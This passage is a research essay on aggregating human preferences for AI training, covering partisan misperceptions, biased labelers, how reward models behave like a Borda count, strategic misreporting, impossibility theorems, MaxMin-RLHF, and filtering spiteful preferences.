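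Lees and Cikara also found that Americans with less accurate estimates were more likely to believe the other party was being deliberately obstructive. Telling participants they had been wrong made them less likely to believe this, especially those who had been furthest off. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), in *The general fault in our fault lines*, repeated two of the experiments with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using a local division in each country. They found broadly the same exaggeration and the same benefit from correcting it.

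These corrections changed what people thought of their opponents' motives. Mernyk and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans’ Support for Partisan Violence*, tested more directly whether a correction also reduces people's own hostility. According to their preprint, Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other side's support for violence and willingness to take part in it by 239% to 489%, guessing roughly three to six times the true level. A short correction reduced people's own support for violence by 37% in one study and their willingness to engage in it by 44% in another. Part of the effect remained about a month later. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes a similar result among Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Most people in both groups opposed violence, but each group thought the other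 opposed it less. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned how strongly the other side opposed violence became more opposed to it themselves.

This is what the false-belief explanation predicts, because information about the other side's opinions should not change hostility that is purely a matter of values. Beliefs can also increase hostility. *The effect of perceived interracial competition on psychological outcomes* reports that telling Black and white participants that competition between racial groups was high in their community increased their mistrust and anxiety. A learning system that can choose what people read could therefore create hostility and then record it as their values.

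However, the corrections may not work well outside the laboratory. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that they had no effect when people also received competing information. People nearly always receive such information in politics, since each party has reasons to publicise the other's worst behaviour. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, used evidence that included a panel of 9,810 people and concluded that the effects are less robust and consistent than researchers had hoped.

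People also seem to learn about other groups in a way that keeps the mistake from being corrected. *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* reports that when one member of another group behaved badly, participants expected the rest of that group to do the same, but they did not generalise from good behaviour. With their own group, they generalised equally from good and bad behaviour. Someone who learns this way could meet ten Southbankers, nine of them friendly, and come away more afraid of Southbank. Direct contact may still help if it goes well. Guvensoy (2025), in a dissertation on groups in the UK, Turkey and Northern Ireland, found that people with more positive contact judged the other group's attitudes more accurately, though this correlation may partly reflect who seeks out contact.

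Even a correction that everybody believed would leave a good deal of hostility in place, because much of the hostility is real. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* reports that Democrats and Republicans did dislike and dehumanise each other, though each side thought the other's prejudice was about twice as strong as it was. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Democrats gave Republicans an average of about 19 on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), and Republicans gave Democrats about 18. A Democrat who guessed that Republicans would give her party a 5 and then learned the true average would have less reason to fear them, but she would also have confirmed that they dislike her party.

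In a study described by the University of Michigan, correcting people's beliefs about how competent and trustworthy their political opponents were made the parties avoid each other less, but did not fully resolve their mutual dislike. False beliefs therefore seem to explain a real part of political hostility. Nobody has a stable estimate of how much, and an AI system that subtracted a fixed amount from everyone's hostility would often be wrong.

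### When the raters belong to a side

There is some evidence for the wish for approval too. In Lees and Cikara's nationally representative experiment, people disliked the other party's action less than they expected fellow members of their own party to. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee in which partisans felt more pressure from their own side to hate the other side than most of them privately favoured. Correcting this impression reduced their dislike of the other party and their support for violence. The paper also describes survey data from Pradella in which partisans felt more empathy for their opponents than they expected others on their own side to. If people act on what they think their group expects, a whole group can behave with more hostility than most of its members want.

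An AI developer who collects ratings from such people would record their behaviour but miss their private reluctance. Tzeng and Dignum imagine a milder case at work, in which an employee values honesty but her manager tells her to withhold information from a client during a negotiation. A system that watched her comply might conclude that she cares little about honesty.

Group membership can also affect judgments that are supposed to be about something else. Twitter's Birdwatch programme let users write notes on tweets they considered misleading and rate each other's notes for helpfulness. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2022) found that users were more likely to write negative notes about political opponents' tweets and to rate opponents' notes as unhelpful. Users' politics predicted these judgments far better than the content of the tweets and notes did.

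Birdwatch asked its users for the kind of judgment that developers ask of labelers, so the finding may also apply to reward models. Suppose two answers about taxes are equally accurate, but one uses phrases typical of the left and the other uses phrases typical of the right. If most labelers lean left and rate the second answer lower, the reward model will learn to give its phrases a lower score, including in answers that no labeler has seen. This can happen even if the instructions asked only which answer was more helpful, and even if all the labelers are sincere and none misreport to sway the result.

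As with the 7–3 split, the ratings alone don't show whether a user marked down an opponent's note because it was bad or out of hostility, distrust or a wish to look loyal. A developer who recorded each labeler's politics would see that the two sides rate differently, but not why.

The same labelers might also judge harm differently depending on who suffers it. *Mind the Gap* argues that strong partisans may excuse political violence against their opponents that they would otherwise condemn. Its review of earlier work found only two studies that had explicitly tested this idea. In one, Americans were more willing to inflict blasts of noise on political opponents. A labeler with this double standard would teach a model to tolerate threats against one party but not the other.

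### Morality as a way to gain status

A developer who asks people what is right, instead of watching what they do, may still face this problem. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that morality is in large part a status game, in which people adopt and display moral views to win standing in their group. He adds that people rarely discuss this because admitting that they hold a view for status would lower their status.

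Dai presented this worry to AI alignment researchers in 2021. He thought many of them pictured people as unsure of their moral views and eager to correct those views through careful thought. He believed this was true of moral philosophers and few others. He relied on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which describes moral rules as shared inventions that differ greatly between societies and feel like plain facts to the people who live by them. One of Storr's examples is a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many living donors give to relatives, who would almost certainly know who the donor was.

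If Dai is right, an AI that accurately learned people's stated morals would learn the rules of many competing status games, including rules that reward cruelty to outsiders. He wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which researchers solve alignment than of one in which a misaligned AI wipes out all life.

One reader replied that the contrast was too flattering to philosophers. The reader argued that nearly everyone's morality works this way, and that philosophers just belong to a group that awards status for different things. Dai largely agreed, and asked what would happen to everyone's status games, including philosophers', once people had AI advisers to help them play.

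The same reader also argued, more hopefully, that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that status affects only what they pretend to value. The real values include some concern for other people, though much more for some than for others, so a system that inferred them would learn kinder values than people express in public. Dai asked how anyone would find these real values, and pointed out that people's concern for others has not stopped them from committing atrocities in the name of morality. The reader had no full defence of the theory. The finding that many partisans privately feel less hostile than their party seems to expect gives it some support, at least for political hostility in the United States. But people can also hide hostility that their group disapproves of, which would make them look kinder in public than they are.

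One critic objected that writers who invoke status seldom define it and can use it to explain almost any behaviour after the fact. This is a fair complaint about the broad version of the argument, but a narrower version is testable. It predicts that people will express different moral views when their group can't find out, just as the approval-seeking Northbanker gives 5 instead of 7.

Another participant expected the problem to shrink once people could ask a trustworthy AI what is morally right. Dai replied that people might ask the AI to make them more moral and mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

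## Averaging the judgments of rival groups

A developer who knew exactly what each person valued would still have to combine those values before one AI system could act on them. Most developers pool every labeler's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them, without deliberately choosing a method for combining values. Voting theorists have studied ways of combining preferences since the eighteenth century, and their results explain much of what happens when labelers belong to rival groups.

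### How a reward model counts votes

Suppose 100 labelers compare three plans for the town, x, y and z. Group A is 55 Northbankers, who all rank the plans x, y, z from best to worst. Group B is 45 Southbankers, who all rank them y, z, x. Every labeler judges every pair honestly, so 55% prefer x to y, 55% prefer x to z, and everyone prefers y to z.

A reward model must give each plan a single score. The Bradley-Terry formula given earlier, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), predicts the chance that a labeler prefers one plan to another, where d is the first plan's score minus the second's. No set of scores fits all three percentages. For x to beat y and z by the same margin, y and z would need equal scores, but everyone prefers y to z. The best-fitting scores are about 1.52 for y, about 0.99 for x and 0 for z.

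| Comparison | Labelers who chose the first plan | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| x over y | 55% | 37% |
| x over z | 55% | 73% |
| y over z | 100% | 82% |

The model wrongly predicts that most labelers prefer y to x, but it correctly predicts each plan's average win rate. Plan y wins 45% of its comparisons with x and 100% with z, an average of 72.5%, and the predicted rates (63% and 82%) have the same average. Training raises a plan's score when the plan wins more often than predicted and lowers it when the plan wins less often, so the scores settle where the predicted and actual averages match. A plan with a higher average win rate therefore ends up with a higher score.

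Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds in general, so the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Here y gets 145 points, x gets 110 and z gets 45. Dividing each total by 200, the most a plan could get, gives the average win rates again.

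The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a separate score for every option. In a real reward model, one adjustment changes many scores at once. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues showing that this can make the model score one answer above another even when every labeler prefers the second. Every standard voting rule avoids that mistake, so actual training can do worse than a Borda count.

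The Borda count has some appeal for divided groups because it favours options that many people find acceptable. Here it picks plan y, which is nobody's last choice. But a majority prefers x to each of the other plans, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rule's tendency to pass over such options among its known failures. Whether y is a mistake depends on whether it matters more to give a 55% majority its way or to spare 45 people their worst outcome.

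A routine data-preparation step can settle this question without anyone noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model. Plan x then wins both its comparisons outright and gets the top score, and the Southbankers' preference for y over x disappears from the data.

The winner also depends on which options the labelers see. Suppose the developer adds x′, a paraphrase of x that everyone likes slightly less than x. Group A now ranks the options x, x′, y, z and group B ranks them y, z, x, x′. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for first to last place, x gets 210 and y gets 190, so x wins although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. This helps, but somebody must still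 decide how to measure resemblance.

Pooling also loses most of the information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer other content. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which spares most users a minor inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The researchers proved that no method can always recover people's average valuations from such comparisons alone. They also warned against simply giving extreme preferences more weight, since serving the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

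### How a group can gain by misreporting

Group A can get a better result than y by misreporting its preferences. Its members all prefer y to z, but if they report the ranking x, z, y, they take points from y, the only plan that was beating x.

| Reports | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups honest | 110 | 145 | 45 | y |
| A reports x, z, y | 110 | 90 | 100 | x |
| B answers with z, y, x | 110 | 45 | 145 | z |
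| A returns to its honest ranking | 110 | 100 | 90 | x |

Once A has misreported, B can no longer make y win, but it can stop x, its worst outcome, by pretending that z is its favourite. Plan z then wins with 145 points, though both groups prefer y to z.

Group A can get x back by returning to its honest ranking. B can then get y back by returning to its own, which gives A the same reason to misreport as at the start. As long as each group reports as a block, there is no equilibrium, because A can always respond to B's report with one that makes x win, and B can always respond to A's with one that makes x lose.

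Ordinary labelers may rarely use this strategy, because they would need to know roughly how the other group votes and agree on a response, and most labelers work separately. But a labeler can produce the same data without any plan. Birdwatch users rated their political opponents' notes as less helpful, and a Northbanker who sincerely marks down whatever Southbankers like best will hurt y as much as one who does it strategically.

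A single labeler may be able to seriously damage the result of training. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a method designed to maximise the average value to all labelers. In one case they described, a labeler who strongly disagrees with everyone else exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that no one, including that labeler, cares about. This gives the labeler so much influence that the trained system can be almost worthless to the group as a whole. This is a worst case, and the proof gives no estimate of how often similar cases would occur.

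### Two impossibility theorems

A developer might hope to escape these problems with a better voting rule. Two famous theorems limit that hope.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. He set three conditions for such a rule. If everyone prefers y to z, the group ranking should put y above z. The group's order of x and y should depend only on how individuals order x and y, not on what they think of z. No single person's ranking should always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule can meet all these conditions.

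Reward training meets most of these conditions. A chatbot has countless possible answers, the training accepts whatever comparisons the labelers make, and scores always produce a consistent ranking. Pooling normally prevents any one labeler from dictating the result, and unanimous preferences prevail at least in the idealised case. Reward training fails the condition about irrelevant options. When A moved z above y, the group's order of x and y reversed, although all 100 labelers still felt the same about x and y.

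Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, and comparisons can carry slightly more information. People choose less consistently between options they value almost equally, so how often they choose one over the other partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. Developers can also ask people directly how strongly they feel. Using this information offers a way around the theorem, but it requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

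Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that under any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless one voter always decides the result. The theorem assumes that people may hold any ranking and that at least three options can win.

Reward training has no such dictator and far more than three options, so the theorem applies to a system that always gives its top-scoring answer. Language models choose their answers partly by chance, but Gibbard (1977) extended the result to rules that use chance. The only such rules under which voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences are mixtures of rules in which a single voter's ballot matters and rules in which only two options can win. Neither theorem shows that opportunities to gain by misreporting are common or easy to spot. Both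 also assume that people might hold any preferences, and a wider range of rules can prevent such gains if preferences follow a simpler pattern.

### Protecting the worst-off group

One response to conflict between groups is to stop averaging their preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model trained on pooled data fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The smaller a group's share and the more unusual its preferences, the worse the model fits them. In a test with film reviews, where the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted short text, the trained language model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short.

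Their alternative fits a separate reward model for each group. The developer doesn't need to know which group each person belongs to, because the algorithm alternates between guessing the groups from the comparisons and fitting a model to each. The method then trains the system to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst.

The town example shows how this works if we treat each group's Borda points as a measure of value. Plan x gives the Northbankers 2 and the Southbankers 0, y gives them 1 and 2, and z gives them 0 and 1. Plan y is the best single choice for the worst-off group. A system that can vary its answers does better by choosing x a third of the time and y two-thirds of the time, which gives each group an average of 1.33 points.

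This protection lowers the average from the 1.45 that y alone would give to 1.33. Group size also stops affecting the result, which would be the same if Southbank had five labelers instead of 45. The method also needs a way to tell which group is worst off, and comparisons do not provide one. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but could make the group look better off than its rival, so somebody has to choose a common zero and a common unit for the scores.

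The method also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the Northbankers pretend that y is as bad for them as z. The system still tries to equalise the two groups, so it now chooses x half the time. The Northbankers' true average rises to 1.5 and the Southbankers' falls to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that labelers can sometimes gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF.

A less drastic version sets a floor that nobody may fall below and maximises the average above it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this when each person's values are a weighted sum of known features of the answers. Zero on each person's scale is what they would get if the system chose between two answers at random. Raising everyone's floor as far as possible turns the method into max-min.

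In a test on 2,387 people's preferences over chatbot answers, some people ended up worse off than with random choices, both when the system maximised average value and when it used ordinary pooled training. A floor on each person's value prevented this, but average value fell as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for that fall, because satisfying them made the results much worse for everyone else. A floor would also protect someone who is unhappy only because a rival group is doing well, unless the developer removed hostile preferences first.

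### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked the more basic question of whether training on comparisons gives people much value on average. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average value a system could have given people divided by the average value it gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means people get a third of what was possible. They assumed that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with β again measuring how closely choices follow values. They then looked for the highest distortion across all possible populations.

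Some loss is unavoidable, because a weak preference held by many people can cancel out a strong one held by a few. Take a β of 5 and suppose that 20% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses a over any alternative 99% of the time. The majority hardly cares and chooses the alternative only 62% of the time. Overall, a wins

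0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50,

or half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent between the remaining options, so those comparisons split evenly too. A method that sees one comparison from each person can't tell a apart from the rest, although a is worth 0.20 on average and each alternative only 0.08. If there are many alternatives, the method will nearly always miss a, for a distortion of about 2.5.

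Gölz and colleagues proved that no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, where β measures how closely people's choices follow their values. As β rises, slight and strong preferences produce more similar choices, so the possible loss grows.

Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. If training can change the system freely, the worst-case distortion is at least about β and at most on the order of β². But developers usually keep the trained system close to the original model, and then the worst case can grow exponentially with β. This happens because the reward model fits common comparisons at the expense of rare ones. Suppose most comparisons involve an answer c, which the original model almost never gives. Training must then favor one of two other answers, a or b, based on scores that mostly reflect how each did against c. It may favor b because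 a tiny minority loves it, even though a is far better on average.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the β/2 minimum. It looks for a system whose answers people would choose over those of any rival system at least half the time, without using scores. If majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, it mixes the three instead of ranking them.

For groups in conflict, this guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method with the best worst case can still give a narrow majority everything it wants. In the town, x beats each of the other plans by 55 to 45, so Nash learning always picks x, even though x averages 1.10 Borda points and y averages 1.45. The Southbankers cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, but only because the Northbankers decide every comparison that involves x.

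Asking each labeler for more information may help more than changing the formula. If a developer saw several comparisons from the same person, it could notice that a fifth of people choose option a every time. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, given some assumptions about how their preferences are structured. The time a labeler takes to answer may also indicate how much she cares. Collecting this extra information does not stop labelers from misreporting their preferences.

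### The price of honest reports

A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k labelers, any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, give the group at most 1/k of the value it could have had, or at most 1% with 100 labelers.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. A method that never gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences must either follow one labeler or choose between two fixed options. That labeler may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both fixed options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

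The researchers then added assumptions that rule out such cases. Their method fits a separate reward model to each labeler. Each model is a list of weights on features such as length or politeness, and the method takes the median weight for each feature. Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three labelers give a feature weights of 2, 5 and 9, changing the 9 to 900 leaves the median at 5. With enough data from each labeler, and if the system can adjust every feature independently, a labeler gains very little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible average as the number of labelers and comparisons grows.

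The guarantee covers one labeler acting alone, so it offers little protection against a group. If all 55 Northbankers report the same weights, those weights are the median for every feature, and the 45 Southbankers have no influence.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined another rule that gives people no reason to lie, random dictatorship, in which the system picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A person's report matters only when the system picks her, and then she wants it to be accurate. In the town, the system would choose x 55% of the time and y 45%. The Northbankers would average 1.55 points and the Southbankers 0.9, for an overall average of about 1.26. That is 13% less than always choosing y would give, though each group gets its favourite in proportion to its numbers. In the worst case the loss has no limit, because the lottery gives each person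 equal weight, even when the majority's preference is mild and the minority's is very strong. The loss was limited in all four datasets the researchers tried, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof under certain idealised conditions. A could gain by misreporting in the earlier example because that system always picks the plan with the highest score. They instead consider a system that faces two options at a time and chooses between them with the probabilities it has learned. Suppose it meets the three pairs of plans equally often. With honest reports, it picks y 48% of the time, x 37% and z 15%. When A misreports, it still picks x 37% of the time, but y falls to 30% and z rises to 33%. This leaves the Northbankers worse off, because they like z less than y.

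Real training probably falls between these cases. Groups have little reason to lie when a system samples from what it has learned, but more when developers optimise it strongly for the highest score. Halpern and colleagues note that under strong optimisation, even a small gap in scores can shift a large share of a system's answers. If so, the strength of optimisation affects how much rival groups can gain from manipulating the data, and developers normally choose that strength for other reasons.

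### Values without a common scale

All these methods assume that each person can place the options on a single scale, or at least in order. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that this is not always possible, because values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning there is no common measure for ranking them. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that if Berlin was right, no single utility function can fully represent human values. Better data would not help, because there would be no correct weights to find.

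A reward model cannot represent a person's inability to compare two options. Suppose a Northbanker cannot say whether keeping the holy day matters more than building a school. If she has to choose, she might pick each half the time, and the model would give them equal scores. The model must then predict that adding a small playground to the school plan would tip her towards it, as it would if she were indifferent. But she may be just as torn as before, which the philosopher Joseph Raz treated as the mark of incommensurable options.

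A defender of aggregation can reply that a system could keep a separate score for each value instead of putting everything on one scale. It would then discard only the options that some alternative beats or equals on every score. The same approach works between groups. In the town, it would rule out z, because both groups prefer y to z, and leave x and y unranked.

Spizzirri accepts this as an improvement but argues that it only postpones the problem, because the system eventually has to act. It must then weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Asking every time is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. His example is content moderation, where a platform must either remove a post or leave it up, even when free expression and safety conflict.

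That is also true of judges and town councils. A council can fund a school over a museum without believing it has measured education against art. Its budget records a decision, which people can criticise and later change. A defender can say the same of the weights in an AI system. Incommensurability would then be an objection to describing a reward score as a measurement of what is best, but not to using one to reach a decision that somebody has to make.

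The defender also has a formal argument, which Wojtowicz and colleagues use to justify adding up individual values. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group's preferences over risky prospects follow the standard rules of rational choice, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. Someone who rejects every such sum must therefore reject one of those conditions. The obvious choice for Berlin's followers is to reject the standard rule that the group must be able to rank every pair of options.

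Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The Northbankers would want a system to give religious observance a high weight, and the Southbankers would want it to put trade first. If people have to choose the weights, the two groups can fight over them just as they fought over the plans.

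## Preferences for another group's loss

Even if the residents of the town's two riverbanks agreed to count equally, adding up what everyone values could go badly wrong, because some people value the other side's loss. An AI system that learned these preferences accurately and summed them correctly would reward the people who hold them.

### How a sum rewards hostility

Suppose groups A and B share 100 units of some good, with w_A going to A and w_B going to B. B cares only about its own share. A cares about its own share too, but it also loses half a point for every unit B has:

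u_A = w_A − 0.5·w_B

u_B = w_B

The sum is w_A + 0.5·w_B. Each unit adds one point if A gets it and half a point if B does, so the sum is highest when A gets everything. That division scores 100, compared with 75 for an equal split. A comes out ahead because its dislike cancels half of B's gain, even though A doesn't need or enjoy the units more than B does.

If A loses h points for each unit B has, each of B's units adds 1 − h to the sum. B's units add nothing when h is 1. If h is higher, they lower the sum, so the system would destroy them even if A could not use them. For example, if A and B each have 50 units and h is 1.5, the sum is 25, and destroying B's units would raise it to 50.

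Removing the hostile term leaves w_A + w_B, which is 100 however the system divides the units. In practice people usually get less from each extra unit, since a first meal matters more than a fifth. If the value of a share is its square root, the sum without hostility is highest at 50–50. With hostility left in, so that A loses h points for each point of value B gets, the best divisions are:

| A's hostility (h) | Every unit worth the same | Diminishing returns |
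|---|---|---|
| 0 | any division | 50–50 |
| 0.25 | 100–0 | 64–36 |
| 0.5 | 100–0 | 80–20 |
| 1 | 100–0 | 100–0 |

Diminishing returns soften the effect but don't remove it. A still gains by hating B more, or by pretending to.

Protecting the worst-off group doesn't solve this either. In the original example, where h is 0.5 and every unit is worth the same, a system that maximizes the lower of the two scores will give A 60 units and B 40. Both groups then score 40, but A gets 20 more units than B because it resents B's share.

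### Proposals to leave hostile preferences out

Philosophers raised this problem as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total utility. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority is present upsets them. Removing the minority might then increase total utility. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no real Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was strong enough to outweigh the Jews' suffering.

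Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, argues that many weak hostile preferences can together outweigh a victim's much stronger one. If driving out one family lowers its welfare by 1,000 points and raises each bigot's by 0.01, the total favors driving the family out once there are more than 100,000 bigots. Counting hostile preferences at a tenth of their strength would only raise that threshold to a million, so Chang wants to exclude them entirely. He also gives less extreme cases, such as a close decision on immigration limits that xenophobic preferences might tip.

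The economist Amartya Sen compared two ways of making one person better off at another's expense. In one, the government gives some of a rich person's wealth to a poorer person. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the rich one for pleasure. If both people end up with the same utilities in each case, anyone who looks only at utilities must rate the cases equally. *Laundering preferences* (Robert Goodin, 1986) gives the similar example of a starving person who might gain as much utility from indulging his sadism as from a meal. A developer who has reduced people's reasons to scores faces the same limit, so any reasons to be excluded have to be removed before the scores are added. Goodin proposed "input filters" to do this.

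John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports weighted sums, accepted such a filter. According to the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*, he required preferences to be free of "sadism, envy, resentment or malice". He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice. But he had no exact test for which preferences to drop. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1982), he wrote that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion.

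Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone gets for himself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. A white applicant might support a law school's ban on black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin wanted to leave all external preferences, including kind ones, out of the sum. Otherwise, he argued, a person's prospects would depend on other people's competing needs and also on how much they like him.

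Dworkin called this "double counting". H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring someone's external preferences could equally be called undercounting, and Chang agrees that Dworkin's phrase assumes what it should prove. Dworkin's stronger argument was that utilitarians add up preferences because they think everyone's should weigh the same, so they have a reason to oppose a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences weigh less. Chang objects that this reasoning would also exclude people's preferences for sharing wealth according to John Rawls's egalitarian theory of justice, since that theory competes with utilitarianism too.

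Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the idea of a filter into AI. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, which they would learn from behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the proposal and says that the technology should respond to human values and needs "whatever they are". In slides for a talk, however, Russell (2019) describes people as "nasty" and proposes to "zero out" preferences that show negative altruism, such as sadism, pride and envy. The machine would then satisfy human preferences except for a class that its designers had ruled out.

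### How often people pay to harm others

A filter would matter little if hardly anyone had such preferences. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, tested for them in 116 people, mostly students, at the University of Warwick. Participants sat in anonymous groups of four and won or lost money on bets. Two players in each group also received extra money only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. These favoured players then had about £11 on average, and the others about £6. Everyone could then pay 2p to 25p for each pound of another player's money they destroyed, or "burned", and burning never earned them anything.

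About 62% of players burned money, and the average player lost nearly half of her earnings this way. The share of players who burned didn't fall as the price rose, though the amount they burned was lower at 25p. Some players may have misunderstood the game, but 58% of those who had received a spoken explanation and seemed to understand it still burned money.

These figures probably overstate everyday malice. In the final stage, players could only keep money or burn it, and the experimenters had encouraged them to practise burning beforehand. Most burners hit richer players at least as hard as poorer ones. Players without the bonus especially targeted money that others had received as a gift, which suggests that they objected to an unfair advantage. Some favoured players seem to have burned because they expected an attack. One wrote that he burned first because he knew he was going to be "fried"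 by the others.

Later experiments tried to separate these motives. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) included a version in which only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so players had no reason to strike first. Across his three experiments, 80% of the players who burned or redistributed money treated the rich at least as harshly as the poor. *Egalitarian motives in humans* (2007) reports that people paid to raise others' incomes as well as to cut them, and that inequality strongly influenced both. Someone who pays to help the poor as well as to hurt the rich probably isn't acting from spite alone.

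Plain spite seems to exist. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games designed to reveal it, including Joy of Destruction, in which two players can each destroy some of the other's money. When Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) removed the fear of retaliation from this game, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

People also punish others for being helpful. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it produced 1.6 tokens for the group but cost the contributor a net 0.6. After seeing what the others had given, a player could spend one token to take three away from another member. Each group played together for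 ten rounds.

Players in every city punished those who gave less than they did. In some cities they also punished people who gave as much as they did or more, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens it was roughly as harsh as the punishment of low contributors. Where antisocial punishment was more common, players contributed less. The average contribution was 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In five of the 16 cities, allowing punishment did not significantly raise contributions.

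Revenge explains part of this, since players who had just been punished tended to punish high contributors more in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders and suspicion of strangers as motives. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and greater public tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a correlation across a small number of student samples, so it can't show causation, and the players weren't members of rival groups. But the results suggest that the amount of malice a system learns could depend heavily on where its developers collect the data.

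### Deciding what counts as hostile

The burning game also shows that a filter would be hard to apply. A player with £6 who burns someone else's alphabetical bonus wants another person to have less. She may be envious, or she may think the bonus is unfair, and Zizzo and Oswald accept both explanations. Harsanyi's filter would remove her envy, but removing her view about fairness would exclude a moral complaint.

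A second option, paying the same amount to raise the poorest player's income, could help tell the two motives apart. She would have a reason to consider it if she wanted equality, but not if she only wanted the rich player to lose. The within-group pool in the Halevy game served the same purpose.

Retribution is harder to classify. Many people want a violent criminal to suffer because he deserves it, so they are wishing for his loss. A filter could ignore that wish and still allow punishment for its effects. In the public goods game, spending one token to punish a free rider destroys four tokens in total, one from the punisher and three from the free rider. Each extra token he contributes afterwards produces a net gain of 0.6 for the group, so the group recovers its loss once he has contributed seven more. This defence wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a criminal deserves punishment even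 when it does no good. Either keeping or dropping her preference means taking a side in an old moral dispute.

The filters also give different results for preferences that involve no ill will. The Northbankers who want Southbank's shops to close on the holy day may wish their neighbours well. Dworkin would exclude their preference because it concerns how other people live, but Harsanyi's list gives no obvious reason to exclude it.

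Any filter therefore needs a moral judgment, and whoever makes it could abuse it by calling an opponent's ordinary interests malicious. But keeping every preference is also a moral choice. In the 100-unit example, keeping them all leaves B with nothing because A dislikes B. The filter still counts A's needs as much as B's, so with diminishing returns A gets 50 units.

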